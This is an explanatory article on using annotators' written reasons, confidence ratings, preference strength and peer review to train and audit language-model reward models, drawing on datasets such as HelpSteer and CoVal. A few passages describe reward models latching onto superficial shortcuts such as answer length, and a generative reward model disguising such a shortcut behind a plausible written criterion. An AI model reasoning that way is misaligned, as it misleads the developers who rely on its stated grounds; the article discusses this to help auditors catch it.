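# Using annotators' reasons, confidence and peer review to train and audit language models

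## What annotators can record besides a label

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have people called annotators judge what the models write. In the most common form of the task, an annotator reads a question and two answers to it and records which answer is better. That verdict is the label, and most training uses little else. The annotator usually also knows why they chose that answer, how sure they are, how large the difference is and, if they review a colleague's work, whether the colleague's label is right. Developers and researchers can collect these judgments too and use them to train a model or to audit one, which means checking whether it reaches its verdicts on grounds that people would accept.

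### From comparisons to a chatbot

Developers usually use annotators' labels to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to answer users' questions. They then collect annotators' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

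*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A reward model scored text that no person had read, so any mistake it had learned from the labels could pass into the finished model. Annotators still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

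The standard reward model gives each answer a single number, its score *r*. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. If the scores differ by 1, the chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher. Annotators often grade their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Direct preference optimization, an alternative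 method, depends on the same labels but trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

### Reward models that write out their reasons

A single score comes without an explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that compares the two answers in writing and then gives a verdict. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train a new one. They can also derive a score from the verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a version in which the score for A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A" after reading the prompt and writing its explanation.

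Whether the writing leads to better verdicts depends on the test. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to trail older, single-score models on benchmarks. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still finds this on RewardBench, a broad collection of answer pairs, where the best single-score model got 90.4% right and the researchers' own generative model got 86.1%. On RM-Bench, which penalises models whose verdicts are swayed by style, the generative model did better, with 76.1% against 67.7% for the same single-score model.

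The more certain benefit is that people can read the explanation and check it. Checking is worthwhile because a correct verdict can be a lucky guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that lucky guesses are rare in mathematics, where a problem has countless possible answers, but easy in a comparison, where there are only two. Training that rewards every correct verdict therefore also rewards any poor reasoning that came before one.

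*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the human expert read as characters. The expert preferred the second of two answers and gave four reasons. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. o3 recovered three of the expert's reasons; it checked the length and noted that the first answer never mentioned the product's name. o3-mini recovered none. It cited the emoji and the second answer's heading, which promised "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length. This is one hand-picked case, but a comparison of verdicts alone would have rated the two models equal on it.

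### What a bare label leaves out

Human labels also leave out the reasons behind them. Suppose someone describes a rash and asks what it is. Answer A names a likely condition and tells them to see a doctor; answer B does neither. One annotator chooses A for the diagnosis and considers the advice padding. Another chooses A for the advice and thinks a chatbot shouldn't diagnose anything. Both record "A". If they then compared an answer that only diagnoses with one that only sends the person to a doctor, they would disagree, and the developer could not have predicted this from their first two labels.

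Vague instructions make this more likely. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. Each annotator may be consistent, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. Researchers have to compare how groups of annotators apply the word, or ask them what they mean by it. If annotators hold different values, a developer might tailor the model to different users, but if they have read the instruction differently, the developer should rewrite it.

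People also draw opposite labels from the same evidence. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators classify film reviews as positive or negative and mark the phrases that supported the choice. Four phrases that one annotator marked as grounds for "positive" overlapped with phrases that another marked as grounds for "negative". One began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The second annotator had misclassified the reviews, and the marks show which passages that annotator misread.

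Two answers can differ in length, layout, tone and facts at once, and a label without a reason does not show a program which difference decided the annotator's choice. With enough examples, the program may learn this. But if longer answers happen to win more often, length alone will predict many labels correctly, and scoring the program only on correct labels does little to discourage this shortcut. Chen and colleagues add that a generative reward model can hide such a shortcut by writing a plausible criterion around the superficial difference it relied on.

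### One record with every signal

Annotators can supply more than a label, as this invented record shows. A user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. Answer B gives twice the figure in answer A, and the two otherwise read alike. The annotator thinks they remember A's figure from the packet.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | A |
| Preference strength | much better (3 of 3) |
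| Rationale | "B's daily maximum looks wrong. Someone who followed it could come to harm." |
| Confidence | 70% sure that B's figure is wrong |
| Peer review | A second annotator looks up the dose and accepts or rejects the reason |

A rationale is the reason an annotator gives for a label. The annotator could highlight the figure in answer B, which is quick and shows where the problem is. But the reader has to guess what the problem is, and an annotator can't highlight something the answer left out. Free text, as in the table, can explain the problem and point out omissions. It is harder for a program to compare, because two people will word the same objection differently and may put several objections in one sentence. A list of points helps with that. Here the list would have two entries: B's figure is wrong, and following it could cause harm. Each is an atomic rationale, a single point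 that someone can check without settling the rest.

Preference strength is how much better the annotator finds one answer than the other. The three-step scale in the record follows *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators marked one of two answers as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other.

Confidence is the annotator's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. In this record, doubt about the dose is also doubt about the label, because the dose is the annotator's only basis for choosing it. If B's figure is correct, B is the better answer. Stated confidence is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the labels are right, which is called calibration. About seven in ten of the labels an annotator gives at 70% confidence should turn out to be right.

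People easily confuse strength with confidence, because both seem to measure how firmly the annotator prefers A. In the rationale, the annotator explains that they wrote "much better" because of possible harm to the user, and 70% because they were unsure of their memory of the packet. If both answers in another pair gave the right dose and A was a little easier to read, an annotator might call A "slightly better" and be 95% sure.

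Combining confidence and strength of preference into one number hides which labels need checking. If the first annotator is wrong, B is much better by the same margin, so the expected preference is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 in favour of A. For the second pair, it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9. The results are close, but somebody should look up the dose in the first pair before a model learns from it, while the second pair needs no further checking. The standard reward model can't represent this distinction either. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% chance that people prefer A corresponds to a modest score gap of about 0.85, and the model would also represent a modest preference as a modest gap.

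Agreement is the degree to which different annotators give the same label. Researchers compute it from several annotators' labels, so no single annotator records it. They often correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa. If two annotators agree on 80% of comparisons, and each chooses A half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A weighted version treats "A is much better" against "B is much better" as a larger disagreement than two opposite "slightly better" votes. Another statistic, alpha, also corrects for chance and can be used with larger groups and missing labels.

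Annotators may disagree for valid reasons, a phenomenon researchers call human label variation, so low agreement does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The annotators who disagree may each be quite certain. *HelpSteer2-Preference* calls comparisons "low-confidence" when the votes nearly cancel out, but this measures disagreement between annotators, who never stated how sure they were.

Peer review is a stronger check than a second label. An annotator who labels the painkiller pair without seeing the first record adds to the measure of agreement but may rely on an equally hazy memory. A reviewer sees the reason and can check it against the leaflet. If the leaflet gives A's figure, the label stands and the 70% confidence can rise. If it gives B's figure, the reason and the label are both wrong, and the pair is removed or its label reversed so that it does not teach the reward model to favour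 an incorrect dose. Peer validation is a stricter standard that requires a majority of the other annotators to accept both the label and the reason.

### Where the practice comes from

Zaidan and colleagues introduced rationales, the phrases in a text that support its label, in 2007 as a way to train classifiers with fewer labels. One of the three researchers marked these phrases in 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine per review. For each marked phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and marking phrases in only half of the reviews was enough to reach 91.7%. In a timing study, three of the four participants took about twice as long to mark phrases and choose a label as to choose a label alone, and the fourth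 took more than four times as long. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) added a statistical model of how an annotator decides which phrases to mark. Later projects asked annotators to explain labels in their own words. In 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* added reasons to open preference data. To its creators' knowledge, it was the first public general-purpose collection of comparisons with human-written justifications.

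### Training and auditing

In training, a developer could give the painkiller pair more weight because the difference is large, or less weight because the annotator is unsure. The developer could also use the two written points as a target for what a generative reward model should notice. In an audit, researchers have an already trained model judge the same pair and compare its reasons with the human ones. A model that prefers A because B "is less clearly laid out" fails the audit even though its label is correct.

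Training needs far more records than an audit does, and reasons are expensive to collect. Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000 had human critiques, and much of their method is designed to extend those critiques to the rest. A few hundred records can be enough for an audit, but they must be accurate, because a wrong human reason in a small test set counts against a model that avoided the mistake. The audit records must also be kept out of training. A model trained on the note about the painkiller may repeat it, and an auditor then cannot tell whether the model would have caught the wrong dose in a pair it had never seen.

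## Collecting written reasons

The annotator in the painkiller example explained the choice in two sentences of free text. The task designer could have asked for the same reason in another form, and the form limits what anyone can do with the reason later.

| Form | What the annotator enters | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text | Highlights the daily maximum in answer B | Quick, and points to an exact place | Doesn't explain the problem or show omissions |
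| Free text | "B's daily maximum looks wrong. Someone who followed it could come to harm." | Has room for any objection | Hard for a program to compare |
| Atomic points | 1. B's daily maximum is too high. 2. Taking that much could cause harm. | A reviewer can accept one point and reject the other | Somebody has to do the splitting |
| Rubric items with weights | "Give the daily maximum in the leaflet": +10. "Warn against taking more": +6. | Applies to any answer to the same question | Loses the comparison between A and B |

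A rubric item is one written criterion for what an answer should do or avoid, and its weight records how much the annotator cares about it. Because a rubric item describes the answer the annotator wants, while the other forms describe only answers A and B, a developer can use it to score answers that no annotator has seen. It takes more work to write, because the annotator has to turn a complaint about one text into a rule. The annotator may also add criteria only because the form asks for them. The second item in the table may be an example, since the annotator never objected to a missing warning.

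### What writing costs

Zaidan and colleagues found that marking phrases can double an annotator's time. For written reasons, word limits give an idea of how much work is involved. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 10 to 50 words on why they preferred an answer. The guidelines also asked for 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each of the two answers, for a total of 110 to 550 words per comparison.

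Someone who types 40 words a minute would need about 3 to 14 minutes for that. Paying three annotators an assumed $20 an hour would cost $2.75 to $13.75 per comparison, or $110,000 to $550,000 for 40,000 comparisons, roughly the size of this dataset. The short preference reasons alone would cost $10,000 to $50,000. These sums cover only typing, not reading, thinking or looking things up.

### When to ask, and for how much

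Annotators can write their reasons before or after choosing an answer. Writing first makes them look for differences before taking a side, but they may then choose whichever answer fits what they happened to write. If they choose first, they may defend a choice they made on other grounds. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used an order between these two, in which annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose one and justified the choice.

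About 85% of those justifications open with the verdict. The researchers separated the verdict from the rest so that anyone training a model can put it first or last, though moving it doesn't change the order in which the annotator thought.

If the text box is compulsory, every label comes with some text, even when the annotator has nothing to add. An optional box takes less of annotators' time, but those who fill it in probably hold stronger views or write more easily than the rest, so their reasons may not represent everyone who gave the same label.

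Asking one annotator for several reasons can bring out smaller flaws, though an annotator who found only one flaw may pad the list. A designer can instead ask several annotators for one reason each, which also shows which objections more than one person raised. This takes more annotator time, because each annotator has to read both answers.

### Free text in the HelpSteer collections

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA sent each pair of answers to between three and five annotators. Their guidelines put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The guidelines gave little advice on how to write a justification, and their sample justifications differ in how much a reader can check. One cites the worse answer's use of capitals in a list that the user wanted marked with lower-case letters. Another cites "style and formatting" as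 part of the reason for preferring an answer on photosynthesis, but mentions no particular feature of either.

The researchers wanted every justification to include a verdict in a fixed form that a program could read, but 7.6% had none. Some annotators listed strengths and weaknesses without choosing. Others compared the answers on a single quality, or wrote that the two were equally good, although the form didn't offer a tie. The researchers considered having a language model rewrite these texts, or adding a verdict based on the recorded score. They discarded the texts instead, because a model might invent something and an added sentence might contradict the rest. This was cautious, but it also removed evidence that some annotators chose an answer only because the form required it.

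The remaining 24,698 justifications average four sentences and 483 characters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the same team set much stricter rules. Annotators had to open with the verdict and keep to one or two sentences, without lists, links, first-person statements or vague remarks. The average length fell to 215 characters. Uniform texts are easier to process, but the ban on lists makes it harder to extract separate points later. Also, 50 words leave little room for a second or third objection.

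To find out what annotators wrote about, the researchers made a list of words for each topic, such as "accurate" and "missing" for correctness, and counted the justifications that contained at least one of them. For the older collection, they also had a language model decide whether each justification discussed the topic. The table gives the percentage of justifications for each topic.

| Topic | HelpSteer2, keywords (2024 count) | HelpSteer2, keywords (2025 count) | HelpSteer2, language model | HelpSteer3, keywords |
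|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0 | 39.2 | 77.5 | 16.5 |
| Correctness | 12.9 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 66.5 | 30.3 | 49.5 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 46.5 | 23.6 | 31.2 |
| Complexity | 0.6 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2 give correctness shares of 12.9% and 67.7%. Both counts use the same word lists, so the lists can't explain the gap. Correctness ranks first or second in every column and complexity ranks last, but the exact shares are not very reliable.

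The language model found matters of style, such as politeness or humour, in only 5.9% of the HelpSteer2 justifications. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that annotators had followed the instruction to judge substance. They may be right, but an annotator swayed by a friendly tone could also cite correctness, knowing that the guidelines rank it first.

### Splitting free text into points

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, needed to split annotators' comments into separate points for their audit of reward models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They gave GPT-5 the user's question, both answers and the annotators' comments from HelpSteer3, and had it rewrite the comments as a list. Each point had to name a specific problem that the material supported. GPT-5 could add details to make a vague complaint concrete, but not objections of its own. They also told it to merge duplicates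 and leave out neutral remarks, general impressions and statements that contradicted one another.

Under these rules, the painkiller reason could become two points:

1. Answer B's daily maximum, which is twice the figure in answer A, is too high.
2. An adult who took that much in a day could come to harm.

The added comparison with answer A is allowed because it makes "looks wrong" more specific. Adding "B doesn't suggest asking a pharmacist" would break the rules even if it were true, because the annotator never mentioned it. A reviewer can check the first point in the leaflet. Checking the second requires a source on overdoses, because a dose above the recommended maximum may still be safe.

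The split also loses the annotator's doubt. The annotator wrote "looks wrong" and was 70% sure, but the first point is an unqualified assertion. To preserve the doubt, a designer has to store a confidence figure with each point.

Leaving out contradictory statements can discard a correct one. In a case the researchers published, a user insisted that a minister had admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, but got the minister's surname wrong. One annotator complained that the first answer didn't point out the wrong name, but it was credited in another comment with naming the right man. Neither comment reached the final list, although a quick look at the answer would have shown that it opens by correcting the name.

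The researchers inspected 93 lists and judged them faithful to the annotators' comments. The lists could still repeat the annotators' mistakes, because the instructions forbade GPT-5 from making any independent evaluation. The researchers then kept only comparisons with three to seven points, reasoning that shorter or longer lists often came from poor feedback. The 1,000 comparisons in the finished set average 4.37 points. This rule would have excluded the painkiller pair, which has two points, even though a dangerous dose is reason enough to reject an answer. The set therefore probably contains few comparisons decided by one serious flaw.

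The same team collected new comments on creative writing for a second set, CW-Atomic. Three annotators independently compared each of 350 pairs of texts, which included essays, fiction, film reviews and popular science. The researchers kept only the 207 pairs (59%) on which all three agreed. This gives an auditor clear answers to test against, but readers often differ over creative writing for valid reasons, and the filter removes those differences along with any mistakes. A high score therefore shows that a model handles clear-cut pairs, but may reveal little about how it handles those on which readers disagree.

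Wang and colleagues argue that the atomic format requires no extra work from annotators beyond organising their reasons. But in CW-Atomic, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, did much of the organising. It merged similar points, resolved conflicts and removed remarks such as "Language is smooth and fluent". The resulting entries are not always atomic. One popular-science article presented a device called Oz as a professor, cited the wrong journal and named research institutions that don't exist. The published list puts these errors in one entry, although a reader could check each separately. If a model identifies only the wrong journal, the auditor has to decide how much of the entry to count as found.

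### Rating criteria and writing new ones

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) collected reasons in more than one form. To compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. It showed them questions on which people might reasonably want different answers, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each question, participants ranked four answers and explained their choices, in their native language if they preferred.

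After the ranking, participants rated six given criteria from −10 to +10 and could add and rate their own. Positive ratings were for things an answer should do and negative ratings for things it should avoid. A rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more about the criterion.

OpenAI used the free-text explanations to test possible changes to the Model Spec. A language model judged whether the explanations supported a change, went against it or were irrelevant. OpenAI acknowledges that people who explain what they want from one answer have not endorsed a general rule. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

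In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) cleaned and published the criteria. Language-model classifiers removed entries that weren't criteria, such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". They also removed entries that were unclear or irrelevant and ones that no answer could satisfy, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". After further cleaning, 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria remained.

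Criteria that contradicted each other were kept, because deleting either one would have excluded someone's view. For example, for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for relevant Islamic context. A criterion that contradicts itself is different, because no answer could follow it.

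The dataset averages 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants per question. If all six given criteria survived for each question, participants added an average of 9.4 usable ones per question, or a little over one for every two people. The optional box therefore didn't collect a full account of each person's reasons. Participants also didn't see one another's criteria, so a +10 on a written criterion is one person's opinion, while an average of +10 on a given criterion would reflect everyone who rated it.

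Signed ratings are also easy to misread. For example, one participant gave a negative rating to the criterion "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country" for the Senegal question. The participant presumably wanted the answer to discuss Senegal, but a program that ignored the sign would learn the reverse. Hitzig and colleagues also released a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per question, rewritten to have positive weights. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

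### How given criteria can steer people

The six given criteria make the task easier and give participants a shared set to rate. They may also suggest reasons that people would not have thought of, or distract them from their own. Hitzig and colleagues note this possible limitation but did not measure it. In their example on basic income, several criteria are slightly reworded requests for evidence from places that have tried it. Readers can't tell whether participants asked for this on their own or were prompted by a given criterion, because the example doesn't show which criteria the researchers supplied.

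Participants ranked the answers to each question before they saw its criteria, so those criteria could not influence the ranking. But each person worked through as many as 20 questions, and after the first few they knew what kind of criterion to expect.

Instructions may have a similar effect. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators of programming answers were supposed to check whether the code had enough comments. These annotators used words about length or detail in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general questions, and Wang and colleagues consider the instruction a likely cause. The programming answers were also longer, so this is weak evidence. Researchers could test the effect of providing criteria directly by having half of the participants write their own criteria before seeing any.

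The collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Form of the reason | Who wrote it | What remained after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues, film reviews | Marked phrases | One of the researchers | 1,800 reviews, with eight to nine phrases each |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Free text, with little guidance | Every annotator | 24,698 justifications |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Free text, 10 to 50 words, verdict first | Every annotator | 40,476 comparisons |
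| Wang and colleagues, CW-Atomic | Comments that a language model condensed into points | Three annotators per pair | 207 pairs |
| Hitzig and colleagues, *CoVal* | Criteria with ratings | Researchers supplied six; participants could add more | About 15,000 criteria |

A designer who can collect only short free text could still ask annotators to put each objection in its own sentence. This adds little work for annotators and leaves less for a language model to rearrange.

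### Does giving a reason make annotators more careful?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* claims that annotators who must give reasons weigh the answers more carefully, which makes their labels more reliable. It cites the two HelpSteer papers, but they offer little support for this. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected justifications to make the data easier to interpret, and left out the option of a tie in the hope that annotators would look more closely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the high agreement between its annotators to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

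Both projects asked every annotator for a justification, so their results can't show how people would have labelled without one. Written reasons also don't guarantee strong agreement. Before filtering, the HelpSteer2 annotators' weighted kappa was only 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three most similar votes for each pair and removed pairs where those votes still differed widely. Also removing near-ties raised it to 0.878. Some of the original disagreement may have been legitimate.

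The older film-review study offers no clear support, because participants may have spent the extra time marking phrases rather than reading more closely. Annotators who are required to write can also be tempted to paste in text from a chatbot. The HelpSteer3 guidelines prohibited this, and both companies that supplied the annotators took measures to prevent it.

The claim is plausible, but so far it rests only on the word of people who build such datasets. Researchers could test it by planting known errors in some answers, requiring a randomly chosen group of annotators to give reasons, and comparing how many errors they and the other annotators catch. A third group, required to spend the same time on each pair without writing, would show whether any improvement came from the writing or only from the extra time.

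## Collecting confidence and strength of preference

The annotator in the painkiller example also judged that answer A is "much better" and that B's figure is 70% likely to be wrong. Entering both judgments takes a few seconds, far less time than writing a reason. Their usefulness depends on how the form collects them.

| Form | Entry for the painkiller pair | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
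| Probability | 70% | Researchers can compare it with how often the labels are right | Takes some thought |
| Short confidence scale | Medium | Quick | "Medium" varies from person to person |
| Graded preference | A is much better | Shows how large the difference is | Doesn't show doubt |
| Tie | None, because the answers clearly differ | Keeps arbitrary choices out of the data | Offers an easy way out of a hard comparison |
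| "I don't know" | Possible, if the annotator can't look up the dose | Keeps guesses out of the data | Leaves fewer labels |
| Response time | 48 seconds | Needs no extra question | Also depends on the annotator and the length of the text |

When annotators choose between two answers, the probability they give that their label is right should lie between 50% and 100%, because someone who puts it at 40% should switch to the other answer. A word scale is easier to use. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people judge language models by feel, six annotators rated their confidence as low, medium or high. But one person's "medium" may be another's "high", so a researcher who wants to turn the words into numbers has to find out how often each person's "medium" labels are right.

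A project with enough money can instead ask more people to judge each pair of answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' open-ended answers are, collected strong or weak preferences from 25 annotators on each of 500 pairs. The share of votes for one answer measures how far people agree, but they can agree while being unsure and wrong, for example if all 25 vaguely remember the same incorrect figure from a painkiller packet.

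### Ties and "I don't know"

An annotator may find two answers equally good, find both useless, or be unable to tell which is better. If the form offers only A and B, it records all three cases as ordinary preferences.

Annotators often declare ties when they can. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, counted 26% ties among the votes in MultiPref, a public collection of comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details about their users, the figure was 18%. Developers tend to discard ties. Kaufmann and colleagues did so too, although they point out that a tie is evidence of a small difference. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, discarded ties from a public collection of votes on computer-generated music, reasoning that listeners differ in how similar two clips must be before they call a tie.

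For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues allowed no ties. Annotators chose one of six graded options or "neither response is valid", which the guidelines reserved for serious failures. In their example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response says 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but both are wrong because it is already early the next morning in Singapore. The researchers left the "neither" votes out of the data.

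Annotators who saw no difference between two acceptable answers were supposed to choose the shorter one. This rule breaks ties, but it also creates agreement where nobody had a preference. Three annotators who follow it will all record the shorter answer as "slightly better", and a reward model trained on their votes will learn to score shorter answers higher.

Without such a rule, the order of the answers may determine which one an annotator prefers. The HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of the gap came from "slightly better" verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Random ordering prevents that imbalance. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) randomised the positions and found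 no sign that annotators favoured either one.

Not knowing which answer is better is different from judging them equal. An annotator who can't remember the right painkiller dose has no grounds for calling two answers about it equal, since one may be dangerous. A probability scale can record this uncertainty as 50%, but only if annotators know that 50% means "I can't tell" and not "both are fine".

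### What "much better" means

The HelpSteer2 guidelines define each grade of preference by how the two answers differ. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, when the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Better" is for a clear difference where the worse answer is still acceptable. If one answer is correct and the other isn't, the annotator should choose "much better".

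Under this rule, annotators mark the painkiller pair "much better" whether B's figure is double the limit or a few milligrams over it. The rule helps annotators use the scale in the same way, but a harmless error can get the same grade as a dangerous one.

The grades fit the helpfulness scores that annotators gave each answer before comparing them. The correlation between the preference and the difference in scores is 0.90, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences had a difference of three or four points on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have just scored one answer far above another are unlikely to call it only "slightly better".

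When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the pooled votes from grading the pair still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences than scores do, though some of these preferences may come from the instruction to choose the shorter answer.

### Turning several votes into one

Three to five annotators judged each HelpSteer2 pair. Wang and colleagues coded the options from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. For each pair, they averaged the three votes closest to one another and rounded to a whole number. They dropped pairs if those three votes were more than two points apart (10% of pairs) or if the result was 0 (22% of cases).

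The first two cases below are the researchers' own, and the other two are invented.

| Votes | Three closest | Distance apart | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped: too far apart |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Dropped: rounds to 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept as 2 |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | Kept as 2 |

In the last case, two of the five annotators found the first answer much better, and the final label gives no hint of it.

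Together, the two filters keep a pair only if all three votes favour the same answer. Votes on the same side are never more than two points apart, so they always pass. Votes on opposite sides pass the distance filter only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of those rounds to 0. The only disagreements left are therefore about how much better the preferred answer is.

Filtering the votes was bound to raise measured agreement, which accounts for part of the rise in weighted kappa from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. Suppose three annotators toss a coin for every pair. Any two of them match half the time, so kappa is 0. All three match on a quarter of the pairs, and if a researcher keeps only those, kappa is 1, even though the votes are random. With five annotators tossing coins, at least three always match, so taking the three closest votes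 would produce perfect agreement without dropping any pairs.

The HelpSteer2 annotators' agreement of 0.489 is well above chance, and a judgment that three people share is probably more reliable than one they dispute. Wang and colleagues cite the 0.878 as a sign of reliable data, but it covers only the votes and pairs they kept, so 0.489 is the better guide to how well people agree on this task.

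Near-ties still occurred when ties were banned. Under the rule, a result of 0 can arise only when the votes used are all "slightly better" and point in different directions. This happened in 22% of cases, close to the 18% and 26% of ties in the two collections that allowed them. The texts and annotators differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

Kaufmann and colleagues kept disagreement in the data by combining the four votes on each MultiPref pair, each marked "clear", "slight" or a tie, into one score. They counted a clear vote as 1, a slight vote as 0.5 and a tie as 0, subtracted the votes for the other answer, and divided by four. Four slight votes for A give 4 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.5. Three clear votes for A and one clear vote for B give (3 − 1) / 4, which is also 0.5. In the first case, all the annotators slightly prefer A, and in the second, they disagree about which answer is clearly better.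 The score can't distinguish these cases, so a dataset should keep the separate votes too.

### Asking again after three days

If ratings of preference strength are meaningful, strong preferences should last longer than weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model had received personal details about the participant for only one answer in each pair. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

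| Original preference | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences lasted better, but the test is too small to be conclusive. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the true difference could plausibly range from 37 points in favour of strong preferences to 7 points against. Because each person contributed several judgments, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

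The low repeat rates also understate how reliable single labels are, because both choices contain noise. Suppose each choice matches a person's lasting preference 85% of the time. Two choices agree when both match it or neither does, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A repeat rate of 73.9% is therefore consistent with single labels that are about 85% reliable. The same calculation gives a reliability of about 71% for "slightly better" labels. It assumes that people have a lasting preference and always pick a side, but the form also offered "about the same", so some of the 24 choices that changed may reflect preferences that weakened rather than reversed.

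The researchers had also picked pairs with substantial differences, and choices between more similar answers would probably be less stable. They tested their models only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had a preference. This gives cleaner test data, but a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle closer choices.

### When "confidence" measures strength

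Ma and colleagues asked annotators for a confidence score from 1 to 5. For each of 4,027 pairs of music clips, an annotator decided which clip followed the instructions better and which was better music. Annotators could not choose a tie.

For instruction following, a confidence score of 5 meant that one clip met all the key requirements and the other failed, and a 3 meant a noticeable lean towards one clip. A 1 meant that the clips were indistinguishable or the instructions highly ambiguous, so it covered both a tie and "I can't tell". For musical quality, the guidelines defined confidence as the perceived gap in quality between the clips, which is strength of preference. An annotator who was certain that one clip was slightly better had no suitable score, because a 1 fit the small gap but a 5 fit the certainty.

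This makes the scores hard to interpret. In 82% of votes, the annotator preferred the same clip on both questions. Average confidence was higher in those votes than in the rest:

| | Same clip on both questions | Different clips |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.67 | 3.17 |
| Musical quality | 3.73 | 3.31 |

Ma and colleagues think that annotators were less sure when a different clip won on each quality. But the score definitions could produce the same pattern even if annotators had no doubt. Annotators give a low score when the gap in quality is small, and a small gap can easily favour the clip that lost on the other question.

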